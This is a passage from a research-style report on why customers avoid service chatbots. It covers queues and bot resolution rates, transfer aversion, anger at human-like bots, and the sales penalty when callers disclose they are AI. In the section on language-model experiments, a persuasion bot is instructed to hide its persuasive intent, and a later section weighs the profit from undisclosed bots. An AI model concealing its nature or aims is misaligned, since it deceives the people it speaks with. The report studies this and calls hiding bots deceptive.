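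The company decides how long the queue is, and so influences how many customers choose the bot. If the bot settled 60% of the contacts it took, human agents would handle about 96 of every 100 contacts when 7% of customers chose the bot, and about 74 when 44% did. A company that cuts staff lengthens the queue, which sends more people to the bot and makes the smaller staff look sufficient. Customers facing a 50-minute queue can still wait for a human agent, but they are close to being compelled to use the bot.

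Pollsters have also asked people how long they would hold. In Lorikeet's poll, 52.5% said they would stop waiting for a human within 15 minutes and 75% within 30, while 16% would wait as long as it takes. *Should This Call Be AI or Human?*, a July 2026 survey of 2,003 US consumers sponsored by the call-answering company Answering Service Care, found that people would hold for an average of 11 minutes on a routine call and 12.3 on a sensitive one. People aged 18 to 24 said they would hold for 17 minutes on a routine call. Those over 55 said 7, but they were much more insistent on a human for important calls. If both answers are true, the customers who most want a person are also the most likely to hang up before reaching one.

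*Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,001 US adults conducted for Parloa, which sells AI customer service agents. More than half would give an automated system only three minutes, but 85% said they were very or somewhat likely to embrace one that solves their issue nine times in ten.

The experiments by Kagan and colleagues are a firmer guide than these polls to how people weigh time against the risk of failure, because the participants waited and the poll respondents did not.

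### What people would pay

Large minorities say they would pay to reach a person. In a US poll of 1,011 consumers in early 2025 for Kinsta, a web-hosting company that advertises its human support, 41.5% said they would pay extra for access to human representatives. In a British poll by the software firm Quantum Metric, the figure was 40%, according to TechRadar's *Rude Britannia*, although 77% of shoppers in the same poll avoided asking for help in stores, where it is free. Neither figure shows how much extra people would pay.

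Customers respond more favourably to automation when asked about discounts. More than 30% of 8x8's respondents would be more likely to use an organisation that lowered its prices by automating. The share was 45% in London and 20% in Scotland. *Willingness-to-pay for robot-delivered tourism and hospitality services* (2021), an online survey of 1,573 people from 99 countries, found that respondents expected to pay less when a robot provided the service. They may value robot service less, or they may just believe that robots are cheap and that customers should share the savings.

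Wealthy customers report being willing to pay the most for a human. IMD, a Swiss business school, cites a 2024 McKinsey survey in which almost 80% of affluent households said they would choose a human financial adviser over an automated one, even at a premium of at least 0.5% of their portfolio a year. That is at least $5,000 a year on a $1 million portfolio, and very few service contacts involve sums that large.

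A discrete choice experiment, also called a conjoint study, would measure these values better than a yes-or-no question. Respondents choose repeatedly between complete offers, such as a bank account with human advisers at $12 a month and one with digital assistants at $8. From many such choices, the researcher can estimate how much more they would pay for a human adviser. Respondents still don't pay the fee, but they have to give up one advantage to get another.

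Some companies charge customers to deal with a person. Marketplace (2024) reports that Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile charge $5 or $10 to customers who pay their bill by phone with a human agent. According to a table by Elliott Confidential, a consumer newsletter, booking a domestic ticket by phone costs $50 at American Airlines, $25 at United, JetBlue, Spirit and Hawaiian, and $15 at Alaska. Delta and Southwest charge nothing.

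Some customers pay these fees to reach a person, but the fees are a poor measure of what human contact is worth. Someone who phones American may have an itinerary the website can't handle, or no internet connection. The fees also serve different purposes. An airline's $25 is well above the $13.50 median cost of a staffed contact in Gartner's benchmark, so it could earn a profit. A phone company's $5 is well below that cost and looks more like a way to discourage calls. Airlines also waive the fee for their frequent flyers, so their most valuable customers usually pay nothing. Delta also gives its highest-ranking members a dedicated phone line.

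Several such charges have failed. Consumer Watchdog reports that Wells Fargo dropped a $2 charge for calling a representative about something the automated system could have handled, and that Expedia withdrew a phone-booking fee after a few months. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sells a subscription that costs up to $15 a month and includes live support. Customer Experience Dive reports that when Meta suspended some subscribers' accounts by mistake, they got the same ineffective responses as everyone else. They had paid for the promise of a person, so the number of subscribers is weak evidence of what they would pay for a person who could help.

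Many customers also threaten in polls to leave companies that use AI. In Gartner's older survey, 53% said they might switch to a rival if they learned that a company planned to use AI in customer service. About half of Kinsta's respondents said they would cancel over it. If customers left at anything like these rates, companies with bots would have noticed. Answering Service Care asked more narrowly what people would do if AI failed on an important call, and 6% said they would immediately leave for a competitor.

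Even 6% is a lot. Suppose one contact in five is important, the bot fails on 40% of contacts, and human agents never drive anyone away. The company would then lose about 0.5% of customers per contact because of the bot. In the earlier example of a $300 customer, that is close to the loss at which letting customers choose becomes better than forcing them to use the bot. If half the contacts are important, the loss is 1.2%, and forcing customers to use the bot is worse than having no bot. The 6% is a stated intention, so the real loss is probably smaller.

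### Customers who bring their own AI

Many people who avoid company chatbots willingly use other AI tools, so a general dislike of machines can't explain the avoidance. In their most recent service contact, customers in the 2026 survey were about three times as likely to use an outside tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot as the company's own chatbot. Since 7% used a company chatbot, around a fifth must have used an outside tool. Gartner (2026) also reports that outside use nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots has not changed significantly since 2022.

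Customers might be more willing to use an outside assistant than a company's bot for several reasons. An outside assistant doesn't stand between the customer and a human agent, so the customer loses only the time spent trying it. The customer already knows the tool, and the company can't have set it up to limit refunds. Many company bots also do little except answer questions, whereas 58% of the customers who use generative AI have had it complete a task for them. Among business customers the figure is 74%.

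An outside assistant usually can't see the customer's account, however, and Gartner finds that people still come to the company to make a transaction, get account information or settle something complicated. Outside assistants therefore take the easy questions first. If a company gets 100 requests, 60 of them easy enough for its bot, and half of all customers are willing to use it, the bot settles 30 and human agents handle 70. If outside assistants then settle 20 of the easy requests, 80 reach the company and human agents handle 60. The bot now settles half of the requests it gets, down from 60%, though the bot itself hasn't changed. Human agents lose work to automation that the company neither bought nor controls, including work from customers who had refused its bot.

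The next step is an assistant that contacts the company on the customer's behalf. Nearly half of the consumers in a 2026 Medallia report, summarised by Customer Experience Dive, believe that within ten years they won't deal directly with any company because an AI agent will do it for them. Such an agent could talk to a bot, but it could also stay on hold past an 11-minute limit, so a company that relies on long queues to steer people towards its bot could find its human agents busier than before. A $25 phone fee would still deter calls, because the customer would have to pay it.

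## How waiting, failure and transfers put customers off

Contacting a company takes customers time, because human agents usually have a queue and a bot may fail. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people in the United States, in June 2022 and July 2023, about a recent contact with a chatbot or a human agent. Between 77% and 79% of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who dealt with a human agent. But the chatbots settled 34% to 42% of requests, while human agents settled 79% to 87%.

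Fewer than half of the customers the chatbots couldn't help were transferred to a human agent. In the 2022 survey, the chatbots transferred 23% of their users, another 30% had to call a different number, and 13% never got the problem solved. A company that counted every contact its bot didn't transfer as resolved would have recorded a resolution rate of 77%, while its customers reported 34%. It would then overestimate how much work the bot saves, because many of the customers it counted as resolved had phoned instead.

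These figures are based on people's memories, and people probably remember a chatbot that failed to help them better than one that worked. The bots they recalled are also old. One participant described having to pick from four or five options, none of which matched the problem, and language models have since made such menus less necessary.

The 2023 survey also asked people which channel they generally prefer and why. The largest group, 54%, preferred human agents because agents can handle more complicated requests. Only 16% preferred human agents because they like interacting with a person, and 12% preferred chatbots because they dislike it. None of the answer options mentioned wasted time or second queues, which mattered a great deal when the researchers made people wait.

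### The arithmetic of a two-stage channel

A customer who wants to spend as little time as possible can compare the two channels with a simple formula. Let q be the queue for a human agent, t_H the time spent with the agent, t_B the time spent with the bot, and r the bot's resolution rate. The direct route takes q + t_H. If a failed bot sends the customer into the same queue, the bot route takes on average

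t_B + (1 − r)·(q + t_H)

Suppose the queue for a person is 10 minutes, and a bot takes 2 minutes but fails 40% of the time. Customers who try the bot first spend 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 minutes on average, not counting any conversation with an agent. The bot is faster on average as long as it fails less than 80% of the time. Counting the conversation increases the bot's advantage, since only 40% of its users need one.

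Six minutes is only the average. Sixty in a hundred customers finish in 2 minutes, and the other forty take 12, which is longer than if they had joined the queue at once. Kagan and colleagues gave people choices like this one, with the odds and times shown on screen, and many still chose the person. But their bot saved at most a quarter of the average time, whereas the one in this invented example saves 40%.

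### Separating the process from the bot

In the main experiment, each participant made 33 choices between two channels. One had a 20-second queue followed by 20 seconds of service, and always worked. The other started at once, typically took 20 seconds, and had a 50% chance of success. If it failed, the participant faced a 20-second queue and another 20 seconds of service. With these settings, both channels averaged 40 seconds.

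The researchers then varied the success rate (25% to 75%), the length of the first stage (10 to 30 seconds) and the queue after a failure (0 to 40 seconds), one at a time. This made the two-stage channel anywhere from 10 seconds slower to 10 seconds faster on average. Some participants got the same choices with all the times doubled. At the end, everyone sat through three of their own choices, drawn at random, before collecting a fixed payment, so a bad choice could make them wait longer.

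Kagan and colleagues recruited 771 people, kept the 597 who passed their checks, and gave each person one of three versions of the experiment. Someone who cared only about average time would pick the two-stage channel in half the choices, or 5.5 of every 11.

The simplest version of the experiment had no labels and no uncertainty. The two-stage channel always included both stages, and the researchers adjusted the times to keep the averages the same. Participants still chose it an average of only 4.47 times out of 11 with the short waits and 4.32 times with the long ones. Kagan and colleagues call this transfer aversion, a preference for one continuous process over a fragmented one that takes just as long.

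The second version, called No Context, also left out the labels but brought back the chance that the first stage would fail. Participants now chose the two-stage channel much less often, which the researchers attribute to risk aversion over time. Gatekeeper aversion is the combination of the two effects. It is not necessarily a mistake, since a customer with a meeting in 11 minutes can fit in a wait of exactly 10 minutes but not one that may take 12.

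The third version called the channels "live agent" and "chatbot". These labels reduced chatbot uptake by up to about 10 percentage points when waits were long, but made no detectable difference when waits were short. The researchers interpret this as algorithm aversion amplifying gatekeeper aversion. The effect with long waits was barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.046, one-sided), and it was not significant in the two groups combined. The effect of uncertainty was more than twice as large with long waits, and very unlikely to be chance in either group.

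The two-stage process therefore explains most of the gap. If participants cared only about average time, all of them would have chosen the two-stage channel whenever it was faster on average. The share who did was 10 to 70 percentage points lower, and it was well below 100% even without labels. However, the "long" waits averaged only 80 seconds. Doubling the times lowered uptake by 4.4 points, so the reluctance may be greater with a real 20-minute queue, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

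### How much the human agent mattered

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran two tests of whether people dislike bots in themselves. In one, 113 people spent 20 seconds with a chatbot and 20 seconds with a "live agent", then chose one of them for another 40 seconds. Fifty-six chose the live agent. In the other, 100 people chose between a pair of two-stage channels, each with a 50% chance of failure, that differed only in whether the first stage looked like a bot or a person. Forty-nine chose the person. Tests of this size would probably miss a split of 55 to 45, but the results make a strong general dislike of bots unlikely.

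These experiments are weaker evidence that customers don't want to deal with a human being, because the live agent was simulated with pictures and prompts. A participant who wanted company or sympathy had nothing to gain by choosing it.

The third experiment partly fixed this. Two research assistants, who didn't know the hypotheses, played the live agent in a real chat window. Even with short waits, uptake of the chatbot was 7 points lower than when participants had seen only labels. The assistants followed a script to greet participants, ask what type of issue they had and move them on. A more helpful conversation may lower chatbot uptake further.

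In another version, participants held down a button while the live agent served them, instead of tapping keys as they did with the chatbot. Uptake fell by 9.9 points. This result deserves less weight, because when a separate group compared the two actions without labels, 31% said that holding felt more like a live agent and 27% said the same of tapping. Participants may have found one action easier than the other. Across both versions, the researchers recruited 222 new people and kept 177. They compared these people with participants from the first experiment rather than assigning everyone at random at the same time.

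Kagan and colleagues also estimated, from the choices participants made, how much participants disliked each second. They disliked a second with the chatbot almost exactly as much as a second with the live agent, and a second in the queue about a fifth less. They disliked time after a failure 23% more than the same amount of time without one.

In the invented example, 4 of the bot's 6 minutes come after a failure. With the extra weight, those 4 minutes count as 4.9, so the bot route feels like about 7 minutes, which is still shorter than the 10-minute queue. If the bot settles only 38% of requests, the middle of the range in the survey, the bot route feels like 9.6 minutes, nearly as long as the queue. Customers of companies with bots like that had little reason to try them, even if they had nothing against machines.

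### Remedies that leave the bot as it is

If customers object mainly to the process, a company can get more of them to use its bot without buying a better one. A second experiment recruited 539 people, of whom 427 passed the checks. It kept the choices mathematically the same but changed what participants learned about them.

One group saw the average total time for each channel, which participants could have worked out from the odds and times they already had. Seeing it raised uptake of the chatbot by up to 20 points when waits were long, but had no detectable effect when they were short. Part of the aversion therefore comes from the difficulty of the calculation, which a company can do for its customers. Few companies were doing so in 2022, when only about a third of the chatbot users in the survey recalled getting any estimate of the wait.

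An average time can also mislead customers. Someone who reads "6 minutes" and spends 12 may trust the next estimate less. The experiment measured people's choices but not how they felt afterwards.

Being open about what the bot can do had the opposite pattern. With short waits, uptake was 5 to 10 points higher for a chatbot that admitted when it couldn't help than for one that always offered a solution, right or wrong. With long waits, uptake was no different. Customers may care about how a bot behaves when little is at stake, and mostly about the time when more is.

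Kagan and colleagues also considered giving customers priority in the queue after the bot fails. Participants chose the chatbot more often when the wait after a failure was shorter, though the researchers did not test a priority queue directly. They used these reactions in a standard queueing model to estimate how many staff a company would need.

Giving people who came from the bot priority, with a 10% shorter wait, saved up to 14.7% of staffing costs. All three remedies together saved up to 19.7%. The saving was largest when the bot settled half of its requests and the service was moderately busy. When the queue is very short, nearly everyone goes straight to a person whatever the company does, and when it is very long, most people already choose the bot.

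The 19.7% is a best case from a model, and it implies a large change in behaviour. If a bot settles half of the requests it takes and 40% of customers choose it, human agents handle 80 of every 100 requests. Cutting that by a fifth would require about 72% of customers to choose the bot. Neither showing average times nor being open about the bot's limits raised uptake by that much on its own. The model also covers average queues of up to 200 seconds, although participants never faced one longer than 80. The abstract of the published version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, doesn't include the remedies or the 19.7%. It gives an illustrative case in which a company that fails to anticipate these aversions makes poor investment and staffing decisions, which raise its costs.

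In the model, giving bot users priority leaves the average queue unchanged, so people who go straight to a human agent wait longer. Some of the extra bot use comes from making the direct route worse, which is a mild form of the pressure a company applies when it requires customers to use the bot.

In these experiments, a transfer only took up participants' time. Real customers often have to explain the problem again, and sometimes have to find the second queue themselves, so transfers probably put them off more than they did the participants. Warm transfers would spare them from repeating themselves.

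### What one failure does to later use

Participants in these experiments knew the bot's odds of success, whereas real customers have to guess them, usually from the last bot they used. Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people revise guesses like these, though with statistical forecasts rather than service bots.

Participants in the "Algorithm Aversion" experiments forecast how well business students would do, or ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Some first watched a statistical model make 10 or 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model or on a human. The humans' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. Of the 741 people who saw both forecast, 83% saw the model do better. They were still less likely to bet on it than people who had not seen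 it forecast.

The size of the effect varied. The largest of the five studies had 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of people who hadn't seen it at work bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Many people therefore still bet on a model they had seen make mistakes.

Inflated expectations may explain part of the drop. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. Those who had seen its forecasts guessed 15. People also overestimated humans, expecting 17 correct ranks when the true figure was 2. But seeing a human's mistakes did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the human.

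Avoiding a machine after one failure makes more sense in customer service than in forecasting. A phone menu that couldn't change a booking last month probably still can't, whereas the next human agent may know more than the last one. Participants in the forecasting studies reasoned similarly and rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes. But this reasoning misleads customers who don't notice that a company has replaced its bot with a much better one. That makes it important that only 27% of people in Gartner's poll would retry a chatbot after a bad experience.

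Kagan and colleagues did not find that people punish a bot's failures more than a person's. After trying two equally unreliable channels, one with a bot and one with a person, participants split evenly between them. People who already used chatbots in daily life chose the bot channel 13% to 26% more often than those who didn't. Experience may make people more willing to use bots, but people who like chatbots are also more likely to have used them.

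### Anger at human-like bots

A failure does more damage when the bot has raised expectations, and companies often raise them by giving the bot a name and a face. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) studied 461,689 chats with a telecom company's chatbot, which had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing her likes and dislikes. Addressing the bot by name went with lower ratings among customers whose messages contained angry words, but made no difference among the rest. Only 7.5% of the chats had a rating, and customers may have become angry because the chat was going badly, so the researchers followed up with experiments.

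In one study, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. Half of them also read about a late delivery and a customer service line that kept passing them around. They then described the problem to either an "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a portrait and spoke in the first person. Both chats ended with a promise that a representative would be in touch. Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the plain system 2.58. The others rated Jamie slightly higher.

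The human touches did not always hurt. When the researchers made participants sad instead of angry, they were more satisfied with the human-like bot.

Crolic and colleagues attribute the effect to disappointment. People expected more of Jamie than of the plain system before the chat, but afterwards they judged the two equally effective. Angry customers then seem to punish the company for the shortfall. In another experiment, their intention to buy was 2.73 on a seven-point scale after dealing with the human-like bot and 3.57 after the plain one. The evidence that disappointment explains their reaction is weaker, because the test of whether it matters more to angry people than to calm ones was inconclusive.

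The penalty disappeared when customers were warned beforehand that the bot might not be able to help, which fits the finding that openness about a bot's limits raises uptake. It also disappeared when the bot solved the problem. Angry customers who got the product information and delivery date they wanted thought equally well of the company whether or not the bot had a name and a face.

### How far a higher resolution rate would help

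Kagan and colleagues expect reluctance to use chatbots to "drop substantially" once the bots perform about as well as people. Both parts of gatekeeper aversion depend on failure, since a bot that always works leads to no transfer and no gamble, but they shrink at different rates as bots fail less often. The table uses the earlier example of the 2-minute bot and the 10-minute queue. Its last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far customers' times typically fall from the average.

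| Bot settles | Average time | Customers who spend 12 minutes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 minutes | 60 in 100 | 4.9 minutes |
| 60% | 6 minutes | 40 in 100 | 4.9 minutes |
| 80% | 4 minutes | 20 in 100 | 4.0 minutes |
| 90% | 3 minutes | 10 in 100 | 3.0 minutes |
| 99% | 2.1 minutes | 1 in 100 | 1.0 minute |

Raising a bot's success rate from 40% to 60% saves customers 2 minutes on average but does not change the uncertainty about whether it will work. Customers who dislike that uncertainty may therefore respond slowly to the first improvements, and more strongly once the bot fails only one time in ten.

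The bot doesn't have to be perfect to match human agents, though. In the experiments the live agent always succeeded, but in the survey human agents left 13% to 21% of requests unsettled. A bot that settled 80% to 85% would be about as risky to use as a person, and customers wouldn't have to queue for it. Customers would then have reason to avoid it only if they wanted a human for other reasons or hadn't noticed the improvement. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) suggest that the first group is substantial. In their account, customers react more negatively to automated agents because the machines lack human skills, which a resolution rate doesn't measure.

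The effect on customers also depends on how the company uses the savings. Suppose the bot goes from resolving 60% of requests to 80%, and the company cuts staff until the queue for a person grows from 10 minutes to 20. The bot route still takes 6 minutes on average (2 + 0.2 × 20 = 2 + 0.4 × 10), but one customer in five now spends 22 minutes, whereas two in five used to spend 12. The longer queue will probably also send more people to the bot, which the company may mistake for growing acceptance.

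## How customers react to being told it is a machine

Some customers may avoid a bot that works as well as a person because they want to deal with a human. Researchers can test for this preference by keeping the service the same and changing only what customers believe about who provides it. If a bot using the same script sells less after telling customers it is a machine (disclosure), the script can't be the reason.

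Customers who are told they are talking to a machine may assume that it knows less than a person, that the call is spam, or that the company is saving money at their expense. The drop in acceptance after disclosure, called the disclosure penalty, can reflect any of these assumptions as well as a preference for talking to a person.

### An unwelcome sales call

The best-known experiment, reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to six kinds of phone call about renewing a loan. One group spoke to proficient human callers, another to inexperienced ones, and the other four to a bot. According to an INFORMS press release, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), the bot identified itself at the start, after the conversation, after the purchase, or never, depending on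 the group.

The bot that never identified itself as a machine sold as many loan renewals as proficient workers and four times as many as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start, renewals fell by more than 79.7%.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. Some hung up early, but the effect remained after the researchers accounted for hang-ups and unanswered calls. Customers also thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it had sold as well as good human callers. At least part of the effect therefore came from customers misjudging the bot's quality.

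The setting probably made the effect larger, because these customers hadn't asked for the call and lost little by ending it. By contrast, a passenger who phones an airline about a cancelled flight still has a problem to solve after hanging up on the bot. A loan is also a serious commitment, and an automated voice selling one may have sounded like a nuisance call or a fraud.

Disclosure had a smaller negative effect when the bot identified itself later, and among customers who had used AI before. The calls were highly structured, so the result is weak evidence of how customers would respond to a current voice agent that can answer unexpected questions.

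### Offering work to truck drivers

Working with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads, Xu, Dai and Yan found a much smaller penalty in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (2026). An earlier version of the study, *Chatbots in Logistics*, appeared in December 2022.

A bot phoned 11,000 drivers, asked whether they still drove a certain route and offered them a load. If a driver was interested, a person would get in touch later about the price. The sample calls lasted between half a minute and a minute.

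The plain version of the bot greeted the driver and called itself the dispatcher. Another version first said it was an AI customer service agent. Others used interjections such as "eh" and "super", or fillers such as "so, um". About 85% of drivers responded to the plain version, and about 35% showed interest in the load. The table compares the other versions with the plain one.

| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
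|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 points | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 points | +10.1 points |
| Fillers | +7.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 points (not significant) | +15.0 points |

The "11%" in summaries of this study is a fall of 11 percentage points, from about 85% to 74%. The relative fall is about 13%, which is fairer to compare with the 79.7% in the loan calls.

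Disclosure also lost the platform few if any interested drivers. Estimates in the appendix by Xu and colleagues make a fall in interest of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. Among the drivers who responded, interest was 7.5 points higher when the bot had disclosed what it was. Most of the drivers who dropped out at the word "AI" would probably have turned down the load anyway.

Drivers had more reason to listen than the loan customers, because the call might bring them work. They also committed to very little, since a person would settle the price. But the study measured only whether drivers sounded willing to take the load, and it did not compare the bot with human callers.

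Human-like speech offset part of the penalty, but the human-like bot's response rate was still 5.5 points lower when it disclosed that it was a machine. *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, describes the benefit of human-like speech as similar with or without disclosure. That is true of interest in the load.

Drivers told the human-like bot more about themselves, which the researchers think shows they trusted it more. Among 572 drivers who received calls both before and after the platform adopted human-like speech, the response rate rose 6.8 points after the change. That suggests the effect wasn't just novelty, though other things may have changed at the same time. A bot that handles complaints might not benefit as much, because the angry customers studied by Crolic and colleagues punished a human-like bot when it failed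 them.

### The suspicion that the company is saving money

Customers may also dislike a bot because they believe the company uses it to cut costs at the expense of service. Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) offer this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* for their finding that people rate identical service lower when they believe a bot provided it.

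The researchers ran experiments in coffee shops and online, with transactions such as booking a hotel or changing a phone plan. They told some participants that their chatbot was a human, according to University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers*. Science Says' *How to get people to like your chatbot*, a newsletter summary of the study, reports that in an online experiment, satisfaction and willingness to recommend the company were about 8.5% lower when people believed they had dealt with a bot. In a Dutch coffee shop, both were 8.8% lower when a robot took the orders, though customers there could also see and hear the difference.

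A customer who got exactly what she wanted, and quickly, may still suspect that the company kept the savings from using a bot, and resent it. This reaction doesn't fit neatly under dislike of bad results, a slow process or the absence of a person. A more capable bot wouldn't necessarily help, because it would save the company even more.

The penalty nearly disappeared when customers who dealt with the bot got a 20% discount, which shrank the gap in ratings to about 0.4%. When the bot was clearly better than the human, answering everything and much faster, customers rated it higher.

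A discount of that size is often too expensive. In the earlier example, a bot that settles 60% of requests saves the company $3.10 per contact. A 20% discount costs more than that on any purchase above $15.50, so a café could afford it but a phone company could not take $10 off a $50 plan. A smaller discount might be enough. Offering faster service costs the company less, because bots answer quickly anyway. *Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate* (Boegershausen, Castelo and colleagues, 2023), an article for managers, recommends using language models to provide faster service.

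Not every study finds a penalty. *Human Versus Robot* compares a robot and an employee giving information to 200 people in a hotel, and finds no difference in guests' satisfaction or intention to return. A study that small could miss a difference of 8%. But the robot and the employee were available at the same time, so guests had less reason to think the hotel had replaced a person to save money.

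If the suspicion matters, companies could also reduce it by explaining what the customer gains. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, University of Cologne, 2025) describes a planned test of this on 8,000 customers of a large technology company. An AI voice agent would phone customers to arrange appointments, and for half of them it would add a sentence explaining why an AI is calling, for example that the customer will get an earlier appointment. The trial was planned for November and December 2025, but its registry entry still listed no results in June 2026.

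The results may be hard to interpret when they appear. According to the entry, customers are randomly assigned individually, but everyone called on a given day hears the same introduction. If the introduction varies only by day, the trial compares about twenty days of calls rather than 8,000 independent customers, and an unusually busy or quiet day could distort the result.

### Experiments with language models

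In newer experiments with language models, disclosure often makes no difference. Most of these experiments concern persuasion or advice, however, and not customer service.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also read the bot's instructions, including the one to hide that it was trying to persuade them. People in the experiments by Castelo and colleagues also reacted to the motive behind the bot.

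The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to a bot. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Participants also had to complete two rounds of chat before they could move on, so the experiment could not measure how many would have refused to talk to a bot. The truck drivers' penalty appeared in refusals.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) is a better test because some participants believed they were talking to a person. The researchers presented the same kind of system as an AI to 266 people and as a human to 254. The system moved both groups' decisions on personal questions about equally far (1.06 and 1.03 on the study's scale). The result did not change when the researchers left out 68 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. The label did affect how people used the system.

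Some evidence suggests that disclosing the use of AI can still do harm. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews studies in which readers rated identical texts lower when they carried an AI label. It also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations lost trust by disclosing that they had used AI. These findings may not apply to customer service, because a customer who wants a refund is in a different position from a reader judging a text.

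| Experiment | Setting | Effect of believing it is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Sales calls about loans | Purchases down more than 79.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Calls offering loads to truck drivers | Responses down 11.1 points, no detectable change in interest |
| Castelo and colleagues | Online service | Ratings about 8.5% lower |
| *LLMs as Oracles* | Advice on personal questions | No detectable change in decisions |
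| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Political persuasion | No detectable change in attitudes |

The experiments differ in country, task and what they measured, so the smaller effects further down the table don't show a trend. Repeating the loan calls with a current voice agent would be far more informative than comparing these results.

The sales lost to disclosure depend partly on how many customers already assume the caller is a bot, so a smaller loss would not necessarily mean that customers mind machines less. Suppose 20% of customers buy if they believe the caller is human and 4% if they believe it is a bot. If everyone assumes an unlabelled caller is human, disclosure cuts sales by 80%. If half already assume it is a bot, 12% buy without disclosure, and disclosure cuts sales by 67%. If 98% assume so, only 4.3% buy without disclosure, and disclosure cuts sales by 7%. Customers dislike the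 bot equally in all three cases. In the third, a company with human callers would have to convince customers that the callers were human to reach the 20% rate.

Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports that his company's own sales bot, which introduced itself as "an AI shopping assistant", sold to 11.26% of the shoppers who chatted with it, against 11.20% for human staff. The trial had no undisclosed version of the bot for comparison, but it seems unlikely that disclosure cut sales by 80%, because the bot would otherwise have had to sell about five times as much as the staff. Job applicants also seem not to mind much. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) summarises a trial with 70,000 applicants, in which those interviewed by AI voice agents rated the interview about as highly as those interviewed by human recruiters.

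### What a company gains by hiding the bot

A company can avoid the negative reaction by not telling customers they are dealing with a bot, but this is deceptive and increasingly illegal. California has a disclosure law, and since August 2026 EU law has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

An invented example shows how much depends on the size of the penalty for disclosure. A company phones 100 customers. Each call costs $6 with a human caller and $0.50 with a bot, and each sale earns $50 before the cost of the calls. Good human callers and an undisclosed bot each sell to 20 customers.

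| Who calls | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Good human callers | 20 | $400 |
| Undisclosed bot | 20 | $950 |
| Disclosed bot, sales fall by 13% | 17.4 | $820 |
| Disclosed bot, sales fall by 79.7% | 4.1 | $153 |

The company would use a bot if it could hide that the caller was a machine. If it had to tell customers, it would do better with human callers when disclosure cut sales by more than 55%. A disclosure law could therefore keep many human callers in work if customers react as the loan customers did, but hardly any if they react more like the truck drivers.

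The company gains less from hiding the bot when the penalty for disclosure is smaller. Hiding it earns about $8 more per call with the large penalty but only $1.30 more with the small one. If a customer is worth $300, hiding the bot is less profitable than disclosing it once more than one customer in 38 finds out and leaves. With the small penalty, that limit is one in 230. Fines would lower both limits.

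Companies might also compromise by disclosing the bot after the conversation, which reduced the penalty in the loan calls because customers had already heard the offer. But the company still deceives customers throughout the call, and a law requiring it to tell people they are dealing with an AI would probably prohibit this. Disclosing the bot at the start but giving it human-like speech is easier to defend, though the "ums" imitate a hesitation that the bot doesn't have.

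### Whether familiarity will remove the penalty

The best reason to expect the penalty to fade is that part of it comes from a mistaken belief. The loan customers thought the bot knew less than a person, and people who use good bots should gradually stop assuming this. Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers with AI experience, but neither this result nor the choices of daily chatbot users in the experiments by Kagan and colleagues shows that experience changes people's minds.

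Experience with bots can also make customers more wary, as Verint's results for young people suggest. Customers who have spent years with bots that couldn't help them have good reason to hang up when told they've reached another one.

Familiarity with machines may also do little where people feel more obliged to a human caller. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than humans at getting borrowers to repay a missed payment. Handing the calls to humans after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers who had first heard from the AI had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those who had dealt only with humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments. The study did not vary whether borrowers were told they were talking to an AI, so the AI may simply have been worse at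 the job. But people may also find it easier to break a promise to a machine, and getting used to machines could make it easier still.

Customers' suspicion that companies use bots to save money at their expense will probably outlast their belief that bots know less than people, because the suspicion is often correct. Competition could weaken it by forcing companies to pass on the savings, but only if customers notice the lower prices and connect them with the bot.

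## Which tasks customers leave to machines and which they want a person for

Disclosing the bot harmed the lender far more than the freight platform, probably in part because the lender was calling to offer debt and the platform was calling to offer work. Customers' feelings about machines also vary with the task, from booking a flight to having a complaint heard.

### What people would hand to an AI agent

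*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* covers an unusually wide range of tasks, 45 in nine areas of life. It reports a survey of 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, conducted between April and July 2026. Each person answered for one randomly chosen task in each area, rating how much of it they would want an AI system to do if the system could do the whole task, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

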